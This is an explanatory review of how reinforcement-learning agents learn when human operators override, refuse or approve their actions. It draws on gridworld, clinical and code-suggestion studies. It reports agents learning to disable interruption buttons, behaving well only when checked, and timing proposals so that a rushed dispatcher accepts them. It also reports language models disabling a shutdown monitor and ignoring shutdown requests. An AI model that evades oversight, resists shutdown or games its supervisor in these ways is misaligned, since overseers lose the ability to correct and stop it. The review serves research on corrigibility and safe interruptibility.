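An agent that simply did the job would average 1.8. Evolution strategies scored higher by behaving well only when the supervisor was checking. Q-learning did worst and was caught every time, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably the better agent because the supervisor can see from its failures that the reward is wrong. They also cite an earlier experiment outside this toy task, by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a trained filter on its actions.

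They also tested two small grid tasks from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a collection of environments for testing safety problems. In one, the agent crosses a cell where it has a 50% chance of being stopped permanently, unless it first steps on a button that disables the interruption. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa learned to press the button, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa went straight to the goal. Some virtual Sarsa runs switched between the two behaviors, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

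In the other, the agent passes a bottle of whisky. Drinking it earns a small reward, but from then on a random action replaces the agent's choice 90 per cent of the time. Here the results were reversed. Evolution strategies and empirical Sarsa avoided the whisky, while the two algorithms that had left the off switch alone drank it. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's overrides also ignores damage to itself, because in both cases it sees only that the executed action wasn't the one it chose.

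### The conditions for ignoring an override

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) introduced the idea of an agent that learns from its task but not from its interruptions. Its example is a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so the robot receives 0. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, which gives the robot a reason to stay in even though the owner values the outdoor work more.

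Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if its own policy ends up optimal for the task without interruptions, however the operator has interrupted it. They compare the agent's policy with the optimal one in the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. Q-learning meets this definition under certain conditions. Ordinary Sarsa doesn't, but a slightly modified version, which they call Safe Sarsa, does.

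The most demanding condition is that the agent must keep trying every action in every state. Suppose the supervisor in the delivery example stops the robot at the crossing every time. The robot then never experiences what happens if it continues. If its value estimate for continuing started at 0, it stays there, and the short route looks worthless. But with the signal disabled, the robot can cross, and it learns that this is worth 9. It will therefore disable the signal, even though Q-learning is supposed to ignore overrides.

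For this reason, Orseau and Armstrong have the agent obey the stop button with a probability that is below 1 during learning and rises towards 1. One schedule that satisfies their proof sets the probability at 1 − c/log t after t steps, where c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1 and natural logarithms, an agent that has taken a million steps can still ignore about one press in fourteen. A smaller c makes the agent more obedient but gives it fewer chances to learn what it would have earned by continuing. Ignoring some presses may be acceptable in a simulator, but few people would want a real machine to ignore its emergency stop.

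Fixed bans on actions raise the same difficulty. *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (Chen, 2023) points out that an agent that may never take a certain action in a certain state can't learn its value and may settle on a worse policy. A ban that depends on how the agent reached the state can avoid this. For example, a wheeled robot that mustn't turn right twice in a row can still turn right at any given place if it arrives there after some other move. Chen's test for whether a ban preserves the best policy requires a known environment without chance events, so it wouldn't apply directly to a power grid. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents that learn together, and again requires exploration.

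Virtual Sarsa is on-policy but ignores overrides, because its target uses the action that the agent would have chosen next. An algorithm therefore doesn't have to be off-policy to ignore overrides, although *AI Safety Gridworlds* attributes the difference between Q-learning and ordinary Sarsa to Q-learning being off-policy and Sarsa being on-policy.

An off-policy learner can also learn to avoid overrides. Suppose the delivery robot's log records the intended action, "continue", even when the supervisor stopped it. The estimated value of continuing is then 5, the average over the successes and the stops, and Q-learning avoids or disables the signal just as a return maximiser would. This happens because the learner treats the override as part of the environment. Q-learning could adapt to the operator in the previous section for the same reason, since the agent's actions there were its recommendations.

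A designer can deliberately choose which action to log in each task. If the log records the intended action in the whisky task, Q-learning learns to leave the whisky alone. It can still ignore the off switch if the log records the executed action in the off-switch task. Langlois and Everitt note that this method works when the override depends only on the state and on what the agent's policy does there, so it can't represent a supervisor who judges the agent by its behaviour in other states.

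### What policy gradients learn from overrides

Developers commonly train language-model agents with policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can be made safely interruptible, and little direct evidence has appeared since.

Langlois and Everitt ran one test of REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chose among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and a supervisor favoured whichever actions the agent made least probable. Evolution strategies exploited this by putting most of their probability on the worst action, and averaged 0.55. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa chose the best action every time and averaged −0.46. REINFORCE divided its choices between the two better actions and averaged −0.54. Choosing at random would have averaged 0. No real supervisor behaves like this, but the test shows that a policy-gradient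 algorithm can behave differently from all four of the others.

*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) shows that an overridden step contributes nothing to the gradient, because the supervisor's action does not depend on the agent's parameters. The agent learns only from steps where the supervisor does not intervene, so it may stay unreliable in the states where the supervisor intervenes most often.

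An override can, however, change what the agent learns about earlier steps. Half of the delivery robot's trips on the short route return 0, and a method that uses the return of the whole trip attributes that to the choice at the junction. The robot learns to prefer the long route, or to disable the signal. On this reasoning, a policy-gradient agent can learn to avoid its supervisor without learning what it should have done at the crossing. Discarding the interrupted trips would restore the short route's value of 10, but Orseau and Armstrong warn that this is likely to introduce another bias. For example, if the supervisor stops the robot mainly when a car is coming, the remaining records make the crossing look safe.

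It is unknown whether language-model agents learn to avoid being overridden in practice. Searches of preprints turn up no experiment since 2025 that trains such an agent with policy gradients while a supervisor overrides some of its actions, then checks for this behaviour. Developers may have run such tests without publishing them.

The closest experiments examine models after training. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work and checks whether the agent complies. Some agents don't, and their stated reasons include putting the task first. The cause could lie anywhere in their training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts a more suggestive 2023 result by Perez and colleagues. In questionnaires, models with more training on human feedback expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown.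 But that feedback consisted of people's judgements of answers, not interruptions during a task.

Even a training method that ignores overrides wouldn't determine how a large model behaves in new situations. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) examines an argument by Krakovna and Kramar about the many reward functions under which an agent's behaviour in training is optimal. If the agent is equally likely to have learnt any of them, one can construct situations in which it will very probably avoid shutdown. How much this matters for real models depends on how close that assumption is to the truth.

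### Should the agent have a model of its operator?

The previous section gave a strong reason to say yes, since advice that ignores what the operator will do with it can be worse than no advice. The delivery robot example shows a similar problem for an agent that acts, because Q-learning earns 5 on average, while a robot that anticipated the supervisor could earn 8 without touching the signal. An agent that ignores overrides also keeps provoking them, so a person has to keep intervening.

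Overrides contain information too, and a model of the operator helps to extract it. *MILE* (2025) describes a robot that uses a person's interventions to jointly learn a policy for what the person would do and a model of what the person thinks the robot is about to do. The model matters because people step in when they expect trouble. After training, the robot runs only the policy. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyses interventions by real people and uses the robot's recent progress to model when they step in. The same state can therefore prompt an override on one occasion but not on another, which a fixed adherence level for each state would miss.

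But an agent can use such a model to get its proposals accepted. Suppose a grid agent has a proposal worth 10 by its own reward, and what the dispatcher would otherwise do is worth 6. The dispatcher accepts half of the agent's proposals when there is time to check them and nine in ten when there isn't. The agent's expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 if it sends the proposal early and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6 if it sends it late. If the delay itself reduces the expected reward by less than 1.6, the agent does best by waiting until the dispatcher is in a hurry. An agent with no dislike of supervision would still do this if its model of the dispatcher is correct and its reward leaves out the value of the check.

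This problem doesn't arise if the adherence level is the same everywhere and the agent can't change it, as in the simplest model of the previous section. The agent still allows for refusals but can't gain by making them rarer. So a designer can limit the incentive by planning with a fixed estimate of the operator's behaviour, though the resulting advice fits real operators less well.

The incentive to avoid the operator is strongest when that is the agent's whole objective. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents that receive a reward of −1 whenever a supervisor hits an emergency stop and 0 otherwise. If the supervisor stops every action that isn't the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops. If the supervisor prevents just one bad action in one bad state, a great many policies avoid all stops, and most of them may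 be useless. In a simulated moon landing, the supervisor stepped in when the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these interventions stayed away from the ground and never landed.

Pronovost and colleagues get better results by also penalising the agent for departing from an earlier policy that already reflects some knowledge of the task. The agent then landed, and across several simulated tasks the method was more robust to rare, vague or late interventions. The supervisor was always a program, so the experiments don't test whether an agent could learn to exploit a person's habits. They do show that avoiding overrides is a poor substitute for doing the task. A later section covers agents that learn from the operator's acceptance.

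Ignoring the operator makes most sense for emergency stops and for supervision that will end after training. If a person keeps a self-driving car on the road while it learns, the car shouldn't learn to rely on being rescued. The designer must then accept some repeated overrides and treat them as a sign that something, perhaps the reward, needs correcting. Modeling the operator makes more sense when refusals are a lasting part of the work and do little harm, as when a dispatcher often prefers another plan. The agent also needs such a model for planned interruptions. In Orseau and Armstrong's example, a robot that stops for an hour at 2 a.m. every day should leave its tasks in good order beforehand.

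*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to have some of both. The agent can refuse a stop signal without penalty, and its new reward for any action is the return it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. For the delivery robot, taking the short route and accepting a stop scores 10 plus the bonus, while disabling the signal first scores 9 plus the bonus, so the robot takes the short route and stops when told to. It also has no reason to seek out a stop, as it might if the designer gave it a large reward for stopping. The method relies on the agent's predictions of the return it would get by refusing.

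Hudson tested agents on a grid task in which they were supposed to accept one kind of shutdown signal and disable another. Standard training almost never produced this behaviour, even with extra rewards for accepting, while the transformed goal usually did. He also gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected cheating. When the models knew how to disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time, but only 1 per cent of the time when their instructions included the transformed goal. They still tried to cheat about nine times in ten, but the monitor could now detect it. This experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show what training on the transformed goal would produce.

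Engineers can also protect the override itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. That would stop the delivery robot from disabling the signal, but a return maximiser would still take the long route to avoid the crossing, and a grid agent could still wait for a busy moment.

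It would be sensible for a dispatcher's agent to learn from ordinary refusals but not from emergency stops, and choosing what to log makes this possible in principle. But a dispatcher may halt the same switching operation because it looks dangerous or because a repair crew needs the line, and the log entries will be identical unless somebody records the reason.

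## How does a person in between delay and blur the reward?

Even with a complete log that includes a reason for every refusal, an agent may be unable to tell how good its advice was. Credit assignment, working out which earlier decision caused a later outcome, is already hard when the agent acts alone. An operator makes it harder by adding delay and by following only some of the advice, more readily in some cases than in others, and sometimes nobody finds out the outcome.

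### Waiting for the result

Q-learning and Sarsa are temporal-difference methods, which move each estimate towards the next reward plus the estimate for the next state. They can update their estimates before the task ends, but the effect of a late reward travels back only one step per attempt.

Suppose a day in the control room passes through five states and ends with a reward of 1, the only reward that day. There is no discounting, the learning rate is 0.1, and every estimate starts at 0. On the first day, only the last state's estimate changes, rising to 0.1. On the second day it rises to 0.19, and the estimate for the state before it rises to 0.01. The first state's estimate stays at 0 until the fifth day, when it rises to 0.00001. The last state's estimate passes half its correct value after 7 days, and the first state's after 47. With ten states instead of five, the first state's estimate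 would take 97 days.

The agent can instead credit the whole day's return directly to the morning's decision. The reward then reaches that decision in one step, but so do the effects of everything else that happened that day. If each of twelve hours adds independent random variation of the same size, the day's total has twelve times the variance of a single hour, so the agent needs about twelve times as many days to reach an equally precise estimate.

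An operator makes the agent wait longer for each result and reduces the number of results it gets. An agent that controls the switches itself and decides every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day and sees the result of each. If it only makes proposals, and a dispatcher considers ten a day, it gets ten results. A dispatcher who carries out a proposal two hours later also adds 24 five-minute steps between the proposal and its result. The designer can remove those extra steps by treating the proposal, the wait and the outcome as one long step, but the two-hour delay remains.

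A 90-day wait for outcomes limits how often an on-policy learner can revise its policy, even though it needn't reduce the number of records, since a hospital treats many patients at once. The learner needs fresh results from its current policy before each revision, so it can make about four revisions a year, however many patients the hospital has.

A late signal may also be applied to the wrong decision. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) trained agents in a simulated maze, where a program stood in for a human observer. The program gave +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise. In one version, 30 per cent of these reactions came immediately, 60 per cent one step late and 10 per cent two steps late.

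Adding the reactions to the reward helped the agent learn when they were immediate, but the benefit disappeared with the delay because seven in ten reactions were credited to a later move. Arakawa and colleagues got better results with a method that links each reaction to several recent moves and estimates human feedback separately from the reward. It worked even though the distribution of delays it assumed was wrong. In a control room, software can avoid matching a response to the wrong proposal by numbering each proposal and storing the dispatcher's response under that number.

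Agents that act alone also face long delays in reward when their tasks are long. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to write software. One attempt at a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and the reward covers the whole attempt. Suppose the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error and then carries on successfully. One mistake among hundreds of tool calls barely changes the final reward, so training does little to correct it.

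Cursor's remedy is to insert a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives the unavailable tool a lower probability and a suitable one a higher probability. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it, while ordinary reinforcement learning continues on the whole task. Cursor also used the method for coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much it helped. The method depends on a person or program spotting the mistake and knowing what would have been better. A dispatcher who writes down why a proposal is wrong might supply that kind of hint well before the result appears on the grid, although Cursor's account covers only coding.

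Another option is to reward something that happens sooner. *Reinforcement Learning–Based Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Postprostatectomy Incontinence* describes a pilot of a training programme for men recovering from prostate surgery. The agent's reward came from signs such as completed exercises and steady adherence. It excluded clinical improvement, partly because that came late and varied from patient to patient. Earlier rewards speed up learning, but patients who do every exercise don't necessarily get better. An operator's acceptance of advice is a similar substitute.

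### Advice that has only part of its effect

Suppose an agent recommends a treatment that raises a recovery score by an average of 2 points compared with what doctors would otherwise do. If doctors follow the recommendation half the time and otherwise treat patients as usual, the advice raises the score by only 1 point on average. In general, the measured effect of advice is θΔ, where θ is the adherence level and Δ is the effect of the recommended action compared with the baseline.

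To measure this effect, we can compare n cases with advice and n cases without. If outcomes have a standard deviation of σ in both groups, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). How easily the effect stands out from chance depends on this ratio:

θΔ / (σ√(2/n))

To keep the ratio the same, n must grow as 1/θ², so halving θ quadruples the data needed. The table shows this for Δ = 2 and σ = 10, in an experiment with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

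| Adherence level (θ) | Measured effect | Data needed, relative to full adherence | Cases per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | About 390 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | About 480 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | About 1,570 |
| 0.29 | 0.58 | 12 | About 4,670 |

The last row is realistic. In a field experiment that Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite, merchants overrode 71 per cent of a forecasting tool's recommendations. If some of the other 29 per cent matched what the merchants would have done anyway, θ was below 0.29.

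The calculation assumes that outcomes vary by the same amount with and without advice. Partial adherence adds some variation, because only some of the advised patients receive the recommended treatment. The extra variance is θ(1 − θ)Δ², which is 1 in this example when θ = 0.5, compared with 100 from other causes. It matters only when the effect is large relative to the variation from other causes. A treatment that makes results more erratic would also increase the data needed, as would having a few doctors each decide for hundreds of patients, because one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other.

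The effect shrinks further when a benefit depends on several decisions in a row. If patients gain only when the doctor follows all three recommendations, and the doctor follows each independently with probability 0.5, the measured effect is an eighth of the full effect. The agent then needs 64 times as much data.

Raising θ may sometimes take less effort than collecting more data. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, researchers at Alibaba's warehouses changed the recommended box sizes for orders where workers would probably reject the original advice. This reduced non-adherence by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. If θ started at 0.5, the same reduction in non-adherence would raise it to about 0.6 and cut the data needed from 4 times to 2.8 times the amount needed at full adherence.

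### When operators choose which advice to follow

Counting only the cases in which the operator followed the advice avoids dilution, but it can make useless advice look successful because operators choose those cases.

Suppose a grid has 1,000 cases of congestion, half easy and half hard. Whatever anyone does, 90 per cent of the easy cases and 50 per cent of the hard ones clear up within an hour. The dispatcher follows the agent's advice in 400 of the easy cases and ignores it in all 500 hard ones, because experimenting there seems too risky.

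| Dispatcher's choice | Cases | Cleared within an hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the advice | 400 easy | 360 | 90% |
| Rejects the advice | 100 easy, 500 hard | 90 + 250 = 340 | 57% |

The advice has no effect, yet it appears to raise the success rate by 33 percentage points. Even advice that reduced the success rate in easy cases from 90 to 70 per cent could look good, because the cases in which the dispatcher followed it would still have a success rate 13 points higher than the rest.

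If the log records which cases are easy, an analyst can remove the false benefit by comparing easy cases only with other easy cases. This doesn't work when the dispatcher judges difficulty from something that nobody records, such as a phone call. The same problem occurs in medicine. In the records used in *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance*, a study of herbal treatment for a bowel disease, higher doses went with greater improvement. But doctors raised the dose more often for sicker patients, so comparing doses also means comparing patients who differed in how sick they were.

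Selection also affects whether to credit the recommended action or the executed one. Crediting the executed action avoids dilution and lets the agent learn from alternatives it didn't suggest. However, the estimate is valid only if the log contains everything that influenced both the operator's choice and the outcome.

The designer can credit the recommended action without knowing the operator's reasons, because the agent bases its recommendation only on information it has, and the designer can log all of that. This estimates what happens when the agent gives this advice to these people, which is often what the designer needs to know. However, the estimate is diluted, and if the agent always gives the same advice in the same state, the designer has no other advice to compare it with.

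### Randomising the advice

The designer can create a comparison by randomising whether the agent gives advice. In the congestion example, suppose the software shows the advice in a random half of 2,000 cases. Each half contains about 500 easy cases and 500 hard ones, and about 700 of those 1,000 cases clear up. The estimated effect of the advice is about zero, as it should be, no matter which suggestions the dispatcher accepts.

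Statisticians call this an encouragement design because the experiment randomises the encouragement and leaves people free to decide. It suits a hospital or control room where nobody would accept a random choice of treatment or switching action. The designer can also randomise between two recommendations whose estimated values are close, so everyone gets advice and the possible loss is small.

The same experiment can reveal the effect of the action itself. Suppose dispatchers open a line in 80 per cent of cases when the agent recommends it and in 60 per cent when the agent is silent. Congestion clears in 74 per cent of the first group and 72 per cent of the second. The recommendation has raised the share of openings by 20 points and the success rate by 2 points. If the extra openings caused the extra successes, the effect of opening the line is:

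(0.74 − 0.72) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.10

Opening the line therefore raised the chance of success by 10 percentage points in the cases where the recommendation changed the dispatcher's decision. The random recommendation is an instrumental variable because it changes the action but has no other connection with the outcome.

That last condition fails if an alert also makes a tired dispatcher study the screen more carefully, because some of the improvement then comes from the extra attention. The method also assumes that the agent's recommendation to open a line never causes a dispatcher to refuse. Its estimate leaves out lines that dispatchers would open or leave closed regardless of the recommendation, and these might behave differently.

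It also needs about 25 times as many cases as an experiment that randomised the switching itself, because dividing by 0.20 multiplies the error by five. The advice changes only 20 per cent of decisions, even though θ is 0.5 by the earlier formula, because dispatchers already open the line so often.

A rule learned from a perfect experiment can still do worse than the people it advises. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, point out that doctors use information that trials don't record, such as how a patient looks or sounds. In an invented example, half of all patients have a sign that doctors can see but nobody writes down.

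| Treatment | Success with the sign | Success without the sign | Average in a randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| B | 40% | 70% | 55% |

The best rule from the trial is to give everyone treatment A, which works for 60 per cent of patients. A doctor who gives A to patients with the sign and B to the others succeeds with 80 per cent.

An algorithm could match that doctor if it knew which treatment the doctor intended to give. It could also learn from a doctor who always read the sign backwards, by recommending the opposite. Laurendeau and colleagues propose plans that follow the doctor until an algorithm is expected to do better, then switch to the algorithm and use the doctor's earlier choices as extra information. Under their assumptions, the best such plan does at least as well as either the doctor or a conventional algorithm alone.

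The plan stops collecting the doctor's choices after the switch because a doctor has little incentive to report a preference, or even form one, once an algorithm is in control. Trials don't usually record these preferences either. Laurendeau and colleagues cite a back-pain trial with 630 patients, which randomised treatments at the start and again after three months but didn't record what the physicians would have recommended.

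A human-in-the-loop system is better placed to collect this information, because the operator's choice still affects what happens. It could ask dispatchers to enter their own plan before showing them the agent's. That would capture some of what they know and reveal the baseline policy, which the designer needs to estimate θ. But it would also give dispatchers extra work, perhaps when the grid needs their attention.

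### Outcomes that nobody sees

Randomisation doesn't help if the outcome is visible only after one of the possible decisions. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) study a person who is advised whether to act, for example by taking a biopsy, and learns how good the advice was only after acting. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's summary, such a person, even if rational, may never learn how well the machine performs and may keep overruling it indefinitely with some probability.

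In a simplified example, a machine recommends biopsies for patients the doctor would not otherwise have biopsied. If the machine is good, 30 per cent of these patients have the disence, and if it is poor, 2 per cent do. The doctor considers a biopsy worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 10 per cent, and initially thinks the machine has a 0.4 probability of being good. The first flagged patient's chance of disease is then 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 2 = 13.2 per cent, so the doctor does the biopsy.

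Suppose the first two biopsies find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine is good falls to 0.32 after the first and 0.25 after the second. The next flagged patient has a 9.1 per cent chance of disease, which is too low for a biopsy. The doctor therefore stops taking biopsies on the machine's advice, sees no more results and has no reason to change the estimate of 0.25. A good machine has a 49 per cent chance of starting with two failures.

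The doctor has no prejudice against machines and makes the right decision for each patient given the evidence so far. Another biopsy might improve decisions about later patients, but this patient would bear the risk. An agent that learns from the doctor's records also lacks the evidence that the skipped biopsies would have provided. It learns that rejected flags were worthless if the log gives them a value of 0, and learns nothing about them if the log leaves them out.

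Someone therefore has to collect outcomes for a sample of cases where the doctor didn't act. A biopsy may be hard to justify, but a later scan or check-up could reveal an untreated disease. That would turn a missing outcome into a delayed one, which is easier to deal with.

### Treatment advice in hospitals

All four difficulties arise in the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors give fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure (vasopressors), and adjust the doses repeatedly as the patient's condition changes. The patient's recovery or death may come weeks later.

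In 2018, Komorowski and colleagues introduced the AI Clinician, which used reinforcement learning on intensive-care records to recommend doses of fluids and vasopressors. Doctors didn't receive these recommendations, so the researchers looked for patients whose doctors had happened to give similar doses. These patients had the lowest death rate.

Critics objected to the evaluation because agreement with a rule can indicate an easier case, as in the congestion example. Importance sampling, which researchers often use to estimate a new policy's return from old records, also poses a statistical problem. It gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the policy would have chosen. Researchers divide the probability of each recorded action under the new policy by its probability under the doctors' policy, then multiply these ratios over the patient's whole stay.

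If the new policy always picks one dose, a patient gets a weight of zero if the doctor disagrees with the policy even once. Suppose doctors agree with it 80 per cent of the time and decide every four hours for three days, which makes 18 decisions. Only 0.8¹⁸, or about 1.8 per cent, of patients then count towards the estimate. That is about 18 patients out of 1,000, and they may not resemble the others.

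More recent work on sepsis uses larger datasets but still faces these problems. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, studied a narrower decision. Patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis, usually receive norepinephrine first, and doctors vary in when they add a second drug, vasopressin. The agent decides each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin. It learned from the records of 3,608 patients in California, and the team tested its rule on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Again, no doctor saw the recommendations.

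To reduce the delay, the team used a reward that combined death in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up when circulation is poor. The discount factor was 0.99 per hour, so a result 120 hours away had about 30 per cent of its full weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, that weight falls to 0.2 per cent. When the team tried this setting, the link between the rule and survival weakened and was no longer statistically significant.

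The rule recommended vasopressin for 87 per cent of patients, and 31 per cent received it. When the rule recommended the drug and doctors also gave it, the recommended and actual start times fell in the same hour only 14 per cent of the time. In the main analysis, treatment that matched the rule in a given hour was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91), after adjustment for recorded differences between patients.

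Kalimouttou and colleagues tested for selection effects by checking whether agreement with the rule was linked to something it couldn't plausibly affect, whether deaths fell in odd or even time blocks. They found no clear link. But they also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was associated with both agreement and death by a ratio of about 1.46. That threshold is fairly low, given that the records leave out the source of the infection and how soon doctors dealt with it. The team acknowledges that early vasopressin may also be a sign that staff were watching a patient more closely. The result was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave all parts of the reward equal weight.

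The study is a good reason to run a randomised trial, which it says the rule needs before bedside use. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician, likewise cautions in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A trial would also have to deal with doctors refusing recommendations, and it is often unclear which refusals are right. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, a simulation study, discusses the objection that sepsis has no agreed correct treatment to judge a recommendation against. A system designed to improve on normal care will sometimes recommend unusual treatment. Doctors then have to tell an improvement from a dangerous mistake, possibly without an explanation from the system.

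Insulin dosing is an easier problem for a learning agent, because blood glucose responds within hours and hospitals measure it several times a day. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used the records of 12,981 inpatients to build a model of how glucose changes, and the agent practised on this model. Its reward depended on each glucose measurement, with the lowest possible score for dangerously low glucose. The training also penalised doses that differed from the doctors' doses, which limited how far the agent could depart from their habits.

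In the records, patients whose doses were close to the agent's recommendations tended to have the best glucose control. This is the same kind of evidence as the AI Clinician's and has the same weakness. Wang and colleagues also tried the system on 16 patients for up to five days. Doctors could adopt or reject each recommendation and adopted 90.2 per cent. Average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 millimoles per litre, and nobody had an episode of severely low glucose.

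The trial had no control group, however, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from that of ordinary hospital care. When Wang and colleagues planned the trial, they expected insulin adjustment by clinicians to lower glucose by 2.5 millimoles per litre, the same fall they later observed with the agent.

Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, made the missing comparison for a related system. They randomly assigned 149 inpatients at three Chinese hospitals to insulin doses recommended by the system or chosen by senior doctors. Doctors reviewed each of the system's recommendations during morning rounds and could choose a different dose. Both the trial report and *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, describe the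 system as machine learning without identifying it as reinforcement learning.

Over five days, patients in the system's group spent 76.4 per cent of the time within the target glucose range, compared with 73.6 per cent in the other group. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The researchers had decided in advance to count the system as no worse than the doctors if the whole interval was above −6. It was, but the interval also includes zero, so the trial doesn't show that the system was better.

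| Study | Could doctors refuse the advice? | What the researchers measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician, 2018 | No, they never saw it | Deaths in past records, by how closely the doses matched | Fewest deaths where doses matched |
| Kalimouttou and colleagues, 2025 | No, they never saw it | Deaths in past records, by hourly agreement with the rule | Odds ratio of 0.81 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | Yes, and they adopted 90.2% | Glucose in 16 patients, with no control group | Fall from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L |
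| Ying and colleagues, 2025 | Yes, and they adopted 98.9% | Time in the target glucose range, in a randomised trial of 149 patients | 76.4% compared with 73.6% |

In the randomised trial, doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations, so dilution was negligible. If θ is that share, the trial needed only about 2 per cent more data than it would have with full adherence. Randomisation also prevented selection from biasing the result, because the researchers compared whole groups of patients regardless of which recommendations the doctors accepted. But eight refusals are too few to show whether the doctors were catching the system's mistakes or whether patients would have done just as well without their review.

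## What happens when the operator's approval is the reward?

In the insulin trial, doctors accepted or changed each dose hours or days before its effect on glucose appeared. A developer can avoid that wait, and much of the credit-assignment problem, by using the operator's reaction as a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for the outcome that matters. Whether the agent then learns to make good proposals depends on why operators accept them.

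### What an acceptance is worth

Programmers supply such reactions in huge numbers. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, suggests code as a programmer types, and the programmer either accepts it with a keystroke or keeps typing. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) defines the value of a suggestion as the time it saves. The programmer spends some time checking the suggestion, then either accepts and edits it or rejects it and writes the code by hand.

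Suppose a piece of code takes 30 seconds to write by hand. Checking a suggestion takes 5 seconds, and fixing up an accepted one takes another 10. If the programmer accepts with probability p, the expected time with the suggestion is 5 + 10p + 30(1 − p), or 35 − 20p seconds. This is less than 30 when p is above 0.25. In general, an editor should stay silent when p is below:

(checking time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

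Mozannar and colleagues wanted to use the time saved directly, but they couldn't estimate it. Even with records of about 169,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft, their best model explained only 13 per cent of the variation in checking time, and they expected editing and writing times to be harder still to predict. Acceptance was easier to predict. Given one accepted and one rejected suggestion, their model ranked the accepted one higher about 78 per cent of the time. So they used the probability of acceptance as a substitute, and proved that it is a sound guide to time saved under certain assumptions.

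Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at that moment. For a smaller set of 1,096 suggestions, 21 programmers later labelled what they had been doing, such as thinking or reading documentation. A model predicted acceptance correctly 84 per cent of the time with those labels and 62 per cent without them. An agent that learns from acceptance is therefore learning partly about when its suggestions interrupt the programmer.

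### Learning from the Tab key

Cursor, the company behind Composer 2.5, makes a code editor with a similar feature called Tab. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change, which the programmer can press Tab to accept. In the post *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain et al. (2025) explain how the company trains this model on its users' reactions.

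The post gives a simplified reward of +0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model gets the highest expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25 per cent. A designer who wants a different threshold, t, can set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. This method doesn't need a separate model to predict acceptance. Copilot had one in 2022, according to an outside analysis that Jain cites, and it hid suggestions that scored below 15 per cent. Cursor instead uses the policy gradient to change what the Tab model produces.

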